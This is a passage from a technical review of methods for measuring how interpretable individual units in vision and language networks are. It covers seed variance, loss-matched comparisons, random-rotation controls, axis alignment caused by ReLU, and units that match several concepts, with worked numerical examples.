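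### Accuracy and interpretability across many models

Studies that compare many models have conflicting results on whether more accurate networks have more or fewer interpretable units, so researchers have no reliable relationship they can use to correct for small accuracy gaps.

The largest is by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They automated a task from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel in which people predicted which of two images would activate a unit more. A model of visual similarity compares both images with the unit's example images, and the unit's score is the average probability that this method assigns to the right answer over 20 trials. The automated scores for single units had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores.

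Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of −0.54. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in average score between models, which also differ in architecture and training data.

They saw a similar pattern in a single ResNet-50 that they trained for 100 epochs. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose. They hypothesize that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to predict, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A count of unique detectors could rise as the score falls, because a layer full of colour units would be easy to predict but could match at most the 11 colours in Broden.

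Zhou, Bau and colleagues used a different kind of accuracy and found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to score higher. They measured it by training a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to sort three other image collections.

However, the networks form two clusters: those trained on human labels, and self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no such labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs. Two clusters are enough to produce a positive correlation. If every self-supervised network had about 5 unique object detectors and 35% accuracy, and every supervised one had about 40 detectors and 65% accuracy, the overall correlation would be close to 1 even with no pattern within either group. There was also an exception among the supervised networks, as the ResNet trained on ImageNet did best on some object-centred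 images although it had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places.

Findings on monosemantic units, which respond to only one concept, are also mixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one study in which making units less monosemantic improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with model capacity. The review treats the question as unsettled.

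None of these correlations can be used to correct a comparison between regularisers, because they cover different measures and kinds of model and differ in sign. Any correction has to come from checkpoints of the two networks being compared.

### How much seeds matter

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, the order of the images and the units that dropout removes. Two networks trained with the same settings but different seeds will usually have different counts of interpretable units, so a difference between two networks may come from the seed rather than the regulariser.

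The 2017 experiment repeated only its baseline. This design can still support a conclusion if the single batch-normalised network, for example, is far enough from the four baselines. Suppose the baselines had 60, 62, 58 and 64 unique detectors, with a mean of 61 and a standard deviation s of 2.6. A fifth baseline network would fall within the following distance of the mean 95% of the time:

$$
3.18 \times s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{4}} = 9.2
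$$

The factor 3.18 comes from the t distribution and is large because four networks give only a rough estimate of s. The batch-normalised network would need 51 unique detectors or fewer to be distinguishable from the baseline networks. The calculation assumes that batch-normalised networks vary as much as baseline ones, which would take more than one batch-normalised network to check.

In 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained five AlexNets with different seeds, but used them to test whether a unit's properties predict the category it matters to most. They describe one network each for batch normalisation and channel dropout.

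The tables in Dreyer and colleagues' paper allow a rough check on how much clarity varies by chance. The researchers tested dropout, a sparsity penalty, task difficulty and data augmentation (random changes to the training images) separately. Each test included a row that appears to have the same default settings, with no dropout, no penalty, the full set of classes and standard augmentation.

| Network | Dropout test | Sparsity test | Task test | Augmentation test | Range | Change with dropout |
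|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| ResNet50 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 0.4 | +5.3 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 0.7 | +4.1 |

The settings match as far as Dreyer and colleagues describe them. All the networks trained for 100 epochs on a subset of ImageNet, with the same learning rate schedule. Some doubt remains because they give the number of classes as 23 in one place and 26 in another, but list 37. They also do not say whether each row is a single run or an average of several.

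If the settings are the same, ResNet50's clarity varies over a range of 3.4 points for reasons unrelated to dropout, so its 0.8-point gain with dropout is not evidence of an effect. The gains in the two VGG networks are many times larger than their ranges. A strong sparsity penalty raised ResNet50's clarity by 8.7 points, from 47.7 to 56.4, about two and a half times its range.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared seeds directly with regularisers in a much larger experiment, reported in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, networks that compress an image (here into ten numbers) and then reconstruct it. In a disentangled network, each number depends on only one property of the image, such as an object's colour or position, much as an interpretable unit responds to one concept.

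They tested six regularisers meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, on seven datasets, with 50 seeds per setting. They kept the architecture, optimiser and batch size fixed. On average, the choice of regulariser explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The regulariser and its strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A good seed with a poorly chosen strength often scored higher than a bad seed with a well-chosen strength. The longer account, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds a dataset and a measure of disentanglement, and again concludes that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the choice of method.

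A setting's score with one seed still partly predicted its score with another. When Locatello and colleagues took the setting that scored highest with one seed and tried it with another, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. When they tried it on a different dataset, this fell to 59.3%, not much better than chance.

The 41% figure may not apply to image classifiers. The autoencoders learned without labels, so the arrangement of their units may vary more. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found similar counts across repeated training runs of AlexNet.

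Large seed effects also occur outside autoencoders. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), a study of vision transformers, sorts trained models into three regimes: aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. The training data made some regimes more likely than others, but in one configuration, three seeds each produced a different regime.

Reporting only the best seed would also make a comparison of regularisers misleading, because a method with more seeds or more variable results would look better even if the regulariser did nothing. If counts are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three networks is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the best seed for each setting in its main results on synthetic data because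 its proofs concern what sparse autoencoders can achieve. An appendix with ten seeds per setting shows that the seed can substantially change how well the best single neuron matches a concept, although the overall trends remain.

### A comparison with five seeds

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, ten times with each of two penalties on large weights and ten times with no penalty. They measured each neuron's contribution to accuracy rather than its match with a concept, but the same design would suit a count of detectors.

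An invented example with five seeds per condition shows the calculation. Each layer has 256 units, and the figures are numbers of detectors.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82 | 66 | 98 | 74 | 90 | 82 | 160 |
| Regularised | 70 | 84 | 52 | 76 | 68 | 70 | 140 |

The regularised networks have 12 fewer detectors on average. The standard error of that difference is

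$$
\sqrt{\frac{160}{5}+\frac{140}{5}} = 7.7
$$

With ten networks in total, a 95% interval extends about 2.31 standard errors in each direction. It runs from a loss of 30 detectors to a gain of 6, so the experiment does not show that the regulariser lowers the count.

Treating units instead of networks as independent observations gives a different answer. The five baselines have 410 detectors among 1,280 units, and the regularised networks have 350. Under this assumption, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 detectors per network, and the interval would run from a loss of 3 to a loss of 21, so the author would report a reliable effect.

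The second calculation is wrong because the units of one network are not independent. They share initial weights and training images and were trained together, so a seed that is good for one unit may be good for many. Measuring more units gives a more precise count for that network but does not show what another seed would produce. The claim is about the regulariser's effect on networks in general, so the sample size is the number of trained networks.

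The number of seeds needed depends on how much the detector count varies between seeds. With a standard deviation of about 12, as in this example, detecting a true difference of 12 detectors four times out of five would take about 18 networks per condition. With a standard deviation of 6, it would take about five. A researcher can estimate the standard deviation by training a few baseline networks first.

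Using the same five seeds for both conditions can narrow the interval if networks that share a seed tend to have high or low counts together. They do not in the example, where the baseline network with the most detectors shares its seed with the regularised network that has the fewest. Adding dropout or batch normalisation changes training from the first step, so two networks with the same seed may soon have little in common.

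### A comparison matched on loss

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether sparse activity makes a language model's neurons easier to interpret, using models matched on performance. They trained small five-layer models on children's stories. In the sparse model, only the eight most active of a layer's 8,192 neurons keep their values for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the rest become zero. Dense models have no such limit.

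The sparsity limit makes prediction harder, so a sparse model has a higher loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, than a dense model of the same width. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared the sparse model with two dense models, a narrower one with the same loss and one with the same width. To score a neuron, a language model described it from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts activated it, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

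| Model | Neurons per layer | Matched to the sparse model on | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, narrow | 1,024 | loss | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, wide | 8,192 | width | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model's score as 43% higher than the narrow model's, comparing raw scores. Guessing would score 0.5, and the sparse model exceeds that by about 3.5 times as much as the narrow model does (0.366 against 0.105).

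The two comparisons are stronger together than either is alone. The narrow dense model has the same loss as the sparse model but an eighth of the neurons, so width could explain its lower score. The wide dense model rules that out, because it has the same width as the sparse model and still scores much lower. However, it predicts the stories better than the sparse model, so the two are not matched on loss.

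Matching on one property often creates a difference in another. Across their 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to

$$
M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}
$$

where M is the width of the layer and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

The intervals in the table reflect the choice of neurons, not the choice of seed. Each score is an average over 100 randomly chosen neurons from one model, and all 35 models had the same seed and the same order of training data. The gap between the sparse model and the narrow dense one is 0.26. A gap that large would be unremarkable from seeds alone only if a model's average score had a standard deviation of at least about 0.09 across seeds. That would be a lot for an average over a whole model, so the seed probably does not explain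 the gap, but only repeating the training with different seeds can confirm this.

Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints from every tenth of training, which would allow a closer match. An early checkpoint of the wide dense model, which has the same width as the finished sparse model, may also have the same loss. The two would then differ only in sparsity and length of training.

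## Comparing each model with random rotations of itself

Matching networks on accuracy and training several seeds account for differences in how the networks learned, but they do not test whether the count depends on looking at single units. A layer might represent lamps so strongly that almost any weighted combination of its units would match "lamp". To check for this, researchers apply a random rotation to the layer's units, count again and compare the two counts.

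The test grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that the images that most activate a random direction have as much in common as those that most activate a single unit. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a diagonal stroke, while one random direction's top images shared an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. If single units are no better than random directions, rotating a layer should leave its count of interpretable units about the same. The paper's evidence came from looking at a few top images, whereas a count based on overlap scores uses the whole dataset.

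### Rotating a layer

AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, so each map position has a vector f(x) of 256 numbers. Bau and colleagues rotated it as follows.

1. Fill a 256 by 256 matrix A with independent draws from a normal distribution.
2. Factor A into QR, where the columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and R is upper triangular with a positive diagonal.
3. Replace f(x) with Qf(x) at every position of every image.
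4. Find a new activation threshold for each rotated unit, then compute the overlap scores, labels and counts as before.

Requiring a positive diagonal in step 2 makes all orientations equally likely. Software often returns an R with some negative diagonal entries. The matching columns of Q then need their signs flipped.

Each rotated unit is a random direction in the original layer. Its 256 weights have a typical size of 1/16, and the largest is usually only about 0.19.

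Two units are enough to show why the rotation loses no information. Suppose the first responds to dogs and the second to trees, and let

$$
Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}
$$

| Position shows | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 10, 0 | 6, −8 |
| tree | 0, 10 | 8, 6 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first rotated unit responds to both dogs and trees. Multiplying the rotated values by the transpose of Q restores the originals, so (6, −8) becomes (10, 0) again. If g is the rest of the network, computing g(Qᵀr) from the rotated values r gives the same predictions as before, so the two versions have equal accuracy but can have very different counts of interpretable units.

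### The results for AlexNet

In conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, the full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. Any rotation consists of turns in separate planes, and the matrix Q^α turns each plane by α times its full angle, so α = 0.5 reduces a 60-degree turn to 30 degrees. The number of unique detectors fell as α rose from 0 to 1.

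In university class slides on *Network Dissection*, Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo objected that the result depends on which rotation matrix is drawn. They said, for example, that a 90-degree turn between two axes would not affect the number of unique detectors. Such a turn swaps two units and flips the sign of one, so it could change the count slightly. A uniform draw in 256 dimensions will practically never come close to such a matrix, but their request for repeated rotations, with means and standard deviations, is sound. In the journal account, Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and one trained on ImageNet. The count dropped in both networks, but more in the Places network, which they attribute to its higher starting count.

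They also checked that a network can learn from rotated values. They froze the Places365 network up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5, then reset and retrained the three layers above it. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the ordinary pool5 values and to 51.7% with rotated ones, a gap that is small compared with the gain from retraining. A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, so it can cancel the rotation by learning WQᵀ instead.

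Axis alignment also appears in tests that need no concept dataset. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed random directions from AlexNet's conv5 and the last block of a ResNet18 by rotating the activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. Removing a single unit usually harmed the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) paired the units of separately trained networks by how similarly they respond. Two ResNet20s trained from different seeds matched each other better with their original units than with rotated ones, and the match worsened gradually as the rotation grew.

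### The missing test of regularisers

The 80% drop shows that concepts in an ordinarily trained AlexNet align more with single units than with random mixtures of units. Showing that one regulariser produces more interpretable units than another would require rotating the networks trained with and without it.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues give only unrotated counts for the networks without dropout and those with batch normalisation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotate ordinarily trained networks, but compare the regularised ones without rotating them. No rotation of either kind of variant appears to have been published, although rotating the batch-normalised networks would directly test the conjecture that batch normalisation spreads concepts over mixtures of units.

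The closest evidence comes from ResNets, which include batch normalisation as standard. A ResNet-50 has fewer interpretable units after a random rotation, so batch normalisation does not mix the units of every network as thoroughly as a random rotation would. We can't tell whether the drop would be larger without batch normalisation unless we compare a matching ResNet-50 that lacks it.

### Networks without a final ReLU

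Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported the ResNet-50 result in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They suspected that the axes are special because of ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each residual block in a ResNet adds its input to the output of a few layers, then applies a ReLU to the sum. Godfrey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without this last ReLU, and it reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point.

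| Network | ReLU on the block's output | Share of interpretable units under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | fell |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | did not fall |
| ConvNeXt | no | rose |

The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. Part of that gap could come from differences in training, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but used existing weights for the other two. The change under rotation is better evidence because each network is compared with itself, though they tested only one network of each kind.

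Their explanation rests on which changes of basis can pass through a ReLU. Suppose a matrix A transforms the values x before the ReLU. The next layer can compensate exactly if there is a matrix B, with an inverse, such that

$$
\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for every } x
$$

Godfrey and colleagues prove that this holds only if A reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. The rotation from the dog and tree example fails:

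| Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Rotated, before the ReLU | Rotated, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 6, −8 | 6, 0 |
| 10, −10 | 10, 0 | −2, −14 | 0, 0 |

Both inputs give (10, 0) without the rotation, but (6, 0) and (0, 0) with it. No matrix can turn (10, 0) into both results, so a network with a ReLU has to learn features that suit those particular axes. Without an activation function, the next layer could cancel any invertible matrix, so nothing in the architecture would lead training to align features with single units.

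Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the values entering the first ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained. AlexNet lost almost no accuracy in the retraining check because the rotation there came after the ReLU, where the next layer could undo it.

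*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence that activation functions cause the alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders with activation functions that act along axes other than the individual units. The activations clustered around the new axes and showed no alignment with the units. The measured layer had no activation function in front of it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights.

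In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The networks trained to match were more accurate for every layer tested, as would be expected if some axes suit the activation function better than others. But the penalty used to make networks avoid the reference axes could also have harmed learning directly.

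### Other causes of axis alignment

The ReLU explanation does not account for all the results. Godfrey and colleagues also rotated layers inside the residual blocks, and this tended to raise the share of interpretable units, even in the ordinary ResNet-50, which they call surprising. If they took the values directly from a convolution, no ReLU had acted on them yet, but the next ReLU would still have acted on those units.

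Alignment can also occur where no activation function acts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output, in 12 language models. They paired each unit of one model with the most strongly correlated unit of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original units had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than either.

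In a separate set of models, the difference was 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser may contribute, because it scales the update of each weight separately.

Regularisers may also contribute to axis alignment. Dropout removes individual units and batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so both treat the axes differently from other directions. A penalty on the sum of squared weights does not, because rotating a layer leaves that sum unchanged. The penalty could still affect axis alignment indirectly, by changing what the network learns.

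### Before or after the ReLU

A comparison of regularisers has to take activations from both networks at the same point, either before or after the ReLU. A mismatch is hard to detect from the unrotated counts, because a ReLU doesn't change the order of a unit's positive values. If a unit is positive at more than 0.5% of positions, its top 0.5% are the same before and after the ReLU, so the unrotated counts should agree apart from small effects of upsampling.

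Rotating before the ReLU can give a different count from rotating after it, because the earlier rotation mixes in negative values that the ReLU would have removed. Suppose two units have values of 5 and −5, and a rotated unit gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The rotated value is 3 − 4 = −1 before the ReLU, but 3 after it, because the ReLU has already set the −5 to 0. If a researcher rotated one network before the ReLU and the other after it, the drops in their counts could differ even if the regulariser had no effect.

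Batch normalisation usually sits between the convolution and the ReLU, which adds a third place to read the values. Reading both networks after the ReLU is the simplest choice. For residual networks, the researcher also has to choose between reading inside a block and reading at its output, since the ResNet-50 gave opposite results in these two places.

### Units of unequal size

Rotation is sensitive to each unit's scale, which doesn't affect the ordinary count. Multiplying one unit's output by 16 and dividing its outgoing weights by 16 doesn't change the network's predictions or the unit's label and score, but it does change every mixture that contains the unit.

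Suppose 255 uncorrelated units have a standard deviation of 1 and one sky unit has a standard deviation of 16. The sky unit's variance is 256, and the others' variances add up to 255, so the sky unit accounts for about half of the variance of an average rotated unit. If all the units had the same standard deviation, it would account for 0.4%. With the unequal standard deviations, many rotated units would be sky detectors, so the number of detectors could rise under rotation while the unique count fell. This might be why the share of interpretable units rose in the ConvNeXt, but nobody has tested it.

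Batch normalisation changes the scale of units' activations, so it could alter the rotated count without changing what any unit responds to. To prevent this, a researcher can divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before rotating. Subtracting the mean makes no difference, since it only shifts each rotated unit by a constant. De Varda and colleagues standardised units this way in one test, which measured whether a few units are enough to predict a linguistic feature.

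A few positions may also have very large values in many units. They will then be among the most active positions for many of the rotated units, so those units will tend to get the same labels. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and sometimes the last, because those tokens had far larger activations than the rest and inflated the results.

### The shape of the activations

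After a ReLU, a unit has no negative values and is often zero at most positions. A rotated unit combines hundreds of such units with positive and negative weights, so it takes both positive and negative values and is almost never exactly zero. Its values also follow a distribution closer to a bell curve, as sums of many variables tend to. The drop in the count might therefore come partly from this change in the distribution of values.

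Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and is zero for a bell curve. If n independent units have the same variance and an excess kurtosis of κ, a random mixture of them has on average

$$
\kappa_{\text{rotated}} = \frac{3}{n+2}\,\kappa
$$

A unit that equals 1 at 5% of positions and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of 15. After a random rotation of 256 independent units like this, the average excess kurtosis per unit is 0.17. Real units are correlated, so their mixtures will be less regular.

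The activation threshold removes most of this effect because it selects the top 0.5% of positions regardless of shape. Applying a ReLU to the rotated units would make them look more like ordinary units but leave their most active positions unchanged, so it would not be a useful control. Shape can still affect the count in three ways.

Upsampling may also put rotated units at a disadvantage. In a bell-shaped unit with a mean of zero, the values above the threshold exceed it by only 12% on average. In a unit that is nonzero at 5% of positions, with values that tail off exponentially, they exceed it by 43%. If the neighbouring positions are at zero, upsampling shrinks the active region to 2.5% of the position's area in the bell-shaped unit and 21% in the sparse one. Neighbouring positions usually have similar values, so the real loss is smaller, but rotated units may still have smaller active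 regions, which would make the cut-off harder to pass. Setting the thresholds after upsampling, for both original and rotated units, fixes this by making every unit active on exactly 0.5% of pixels.

Rarely active units cause an error in the other direction. Their long runs of zeros can cause them to be falsely counted as colour detectors, and rotation removes those runs. A regulariser that produced 40 such units would therefore appear to have increased the number of detectors that depend on the axes. The researcher needs to exclude these units before counting detectors in either the original model or its rotations.

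The third effect comes from the sign of the weights. A rotated unit with a large negative weight on a dog unit has its lowest values on dogs, but dissection uses only high values, a limitation that Bird also points out. De Varda and colleagues count strong negative correlations as matches. The equivalent in dissection is to score each unit and its negative and keep the better result. The original units need to be scored the same way, using their values from before the ReLU, because most of the highest values of a negated ReLU unit are zero.

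A further control is to mix only a few units at a time, which preserves much of the sparse shape. Suppose 60% of a lamp unit's active area is on lamps, and a unit needs 19% to pass the cut-off, as in the earlier example with lamps on 2% of pixels. If a new unit combines k such units for different concepts, and each contributes equally to its active region, about 60%/k of that region is on lamps. The new unit passes when k is 2 or 3 and fails when k is 4. Plotting the count against k would show whether mixing a few units is enough to cause the drop while the units are still sparse.

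The researcher can also rotate an untrained version of the network. If its count of interpretable units falls too, some of the drop in the trained network may not be due to learning.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose a researcher trains a baseline network, A, and two versions with different regularisers, B and C. For each network, the researcher counts the unique detectors, then averages the same count over several rotations of that network.

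| Model | Original count | Rotated count | Difference | Rotated / original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 48 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 28 | 0.30 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |

The original count measures how many concepts someone would find by inspecting single units. It is 60 for A and 40 for both B and C.

The difference is how many more concepts the single units match than random directions do. It is 28 for B and only 10 for C. B's single units match 20 fewer concepts than A's, but its rotated count is the same, so its single units have lost part of their advantage over random directions. In C, random directions match 18 more concepts than in A. C may represent those concepts strongly enough for them to appear in many directions, or it may have more accidental matches, which shuffling the labels would help to reveal.

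The ratio measures how much of the count remains after a random rotation. By this measure, B is fairly similar to A, and C is very different from both.

The 12 concepts that A's rotated units match may include some outside the original 60, because a random mixture of units can match a colour or texture that no single unit matched. The researcher should therefore save the concept labels as well as the totals.

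Difference and ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. A fourth model whose count fell from 100 to 40 would have a larger difference than A (60 against 48) but would keep a larger share of its count (0.40 against 0.20). De Varda and colleagues found that rotation lowered the correlation between language models by 0.021, or about 8%. In one of their comparisons with human brain recordings, it lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054, which is a smaller difference (0.011) but a larger relative loss (17%).

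A ratio is useful when the two models have different overall scales. *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (2025) uses a "random rotation ratio", which doesn't change when all the measured values grow by the same factor, and divides it by its value before training. But ratios are unreliable for small counts. If a model has five unique detectors, raising the rotated count from one to two doubles the ratio from 0.2 to 0.4. Reporting both counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

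### The number of rotations

Suppose ten rotations of model B give counts of 9, 14, 12, 17, 8, 11, 15, 10, 13 and 11, with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.8. A researcher who drew only the fifth rotation would report a ratio of 8/40 = 0.20, the same as A's, while one who drew only the fourth would report 17/40 = 0.43. With all ten, the standard error of the mean is 0.9, so the ratio of 12/40 = 0.30 is accurate to within about 0.05.

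Using more rotations does not remove the need for more seeds. De Varda and colleagues average over ten rotations and then treat each model as one observation. In a comparison of regularisers, the researcher would likewise calculate one difference per trained network, average these differences across seeds for each regulariser, and compare the averages. Using the same Q for two networks does not make them a matched pair, because their units are in unrelated orders.

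The number of rotations per network matters less once there are several seeds. Suppose the true difference has a variance of 36 across seeds, and the rotated count has a variance of 7.8 across rotations. The variance of one network's measured difference is then 43.8 with one rotation, 38.6 with three and 36.8 with ten. Going from three rotations to ten requires seven more dissections per network but lowers the variance by only 5%, so training more networks would usually help more.

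## Telling a lost concept from one spread over several neurons

Comparing a network with random rotations of itself shows how far its count depends on single units. It does not show what happened to a concept that has a detector in the baseline but none in the regularised network. There are three possibilities:

- **Lost:** the layer no longer represents the concept.
- **Mixed:** the layer still represents it, but along a direction that combines several units.
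- **Moved:** another layer represents it instead.

Dissecting the one layer gives a low score in all three cases.

### Two signals on two units

Suppose a layer carries a signal a for lamps and a signal b for beds. In network P each signal has its own unit. In network Q the two units are

$$
u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}
$$

| Position shows | a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
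| lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| bed | 0 | 10 | 7.07 | −7.07 |
| both | 10 | 10 | 14.14 | 0 |

A linear readout can recover both signals from Q, because a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. If every unit has independent noise with variance σ², the recovered a and b each have noise variance (σ² + σ²)/2 = σ², the same as in P. The next layer can therefore use the lamp and bed signals as well in Q as in P, but someone inspecting Q's units would find one that responds to lamps and beds alike and one that is high for lamps and low for beds.

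Network Q would lose some of this information if a ReLU followed the mixing, because the negative values of v would become zero.

In toy models, researchers choose the features, so they can check directly which ones a network has dropped and which it has mixed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) scores how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. A feature that scores above 0.9 is dedicated, and one that scores from 0.1 to 0.9 shares dimensions with others. Below 0.1, the paper uses the size of the feature's weights to distinguish features the network has dropped from those it has spread thinly.

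In one setting, the toy network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. In the first run, about 8% of features were still classified as sharing a dimension when each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, and 82% were when each was absent from 99%. This happened because the network had not trained for long enough. A regulariser that slows learning could make concepts look mixed for the same reason.

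### Units that match several concepts

Mixing two concepts may not lower the count. Suppose lamps and beds each cover 0.5% of pixels without overlapping, and u's most active 0.5% of pixels are split evenly between them. Then u scores 1/3 for both concepts and v scores 1 for lamps, so Q still has two detectors.

More generally, suppose a unit is active on exactly k separate concepts of equal size. Its intersection with any one of them is that concept's area, and the union is k times as large, so each score is 1/k. With k = 24 the score is 0.0417, which exceeds the cut-off of 0.04, so a unit that mixes 24 unrelated concepts still counts as a detector. It stops counting at k = 25. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit active on two dogs and one cat, which by the same arithmetic scores 0.67 for "dog" and 0.33 for "cat".

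The limit of 24 applies when the concepts exactly fill the active region. If the unit is active on a fraction m of pixels, divided evenly among k concepts that each cover a fraction c, it passes when

$$
k<\frac{26\,m}{m+c}
$$

With m at 0.5%, this gives:

| Pixels each concept covers | Most concepts a passing unit can mix |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 |
| 0.5% | 12 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 |

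A high count is not evidence that units are monosemantic, especially if many labels are for small things such as parts. If a regulariser changed 60 units that each match one concept into 60 that each match five, the count could stay at 60. A partial check is to use the stored scores to list every label above the cut-off for each unit, after merging labels that cover the same pixels.

Some units in real networks serve several concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) picked the best single unit in each AlexNet layer for every Broden concept. About 15% of conv1 units were the best choice for at least 20 concepts when the task was to mark the concept's pixels, and for at least 30 when it was to tell whether an image contained the concept. Some sharing was unavoidable because concepts far outnumbered conv1 units, with an average of 10.7 concepts per unit in the first task and 18.6 in the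 second.

However, a unit with several labels may be responding to something they have in common. One conv5 unit was active on sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, for which Broden has no label. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarises a related proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from neurons that generalise across related patterns.

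### Learned combinations of units

Fong and Vedaldi's main experiment compared single units with weighted combinations of units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. It worked as follows for the 682 concepts with pixel labels.

1. Set each unit to 1 where its activation is in its top 0.5%, and to 0 elsewhere.
2. On training images, learn one weight per unit, so that the weighted sum is positive where the concept is present and negative elsewhere.
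3. Compute the overlap score on held-out images, and compare it with that of the best single unit, also chosen on the training images.

For each of 1,189 concepts, they also trained classifiers to predict whether an image contains the concept from each unit's average activation. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
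|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying images | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, the combination did up to four times as well. In conv5, image classification accuracy levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Marking pixels worked best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

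A single unit is a special case of a combination, so a combination should never do worse than a single unit. When it did, the concept usually had too few training images or was very small. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination classified images worse in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive examples. These failures show that the weights overfitted, so they aren't evidence that the concept belongs to one unit.

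Fong and Vedaldi computed their scores only on images that contain the concept, so the scores cannot be compared with the cut-off of 0.04. For example, a lamp unit's score does not fall if the unit also responds to dogs in images without lamps.

They also compared training methods, so their experiment is the closest of its kind to a comparison of regularisers. Combinations of units did two to four times as well as single units in networks trained on human labels, and five to six times as well in self-supervised networks. They conclude that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. The ratio alone can't show this, because it also rises when the best single unit is weak for some other reason. Researchers should therefore report the single-unit and combination scores alongside it.

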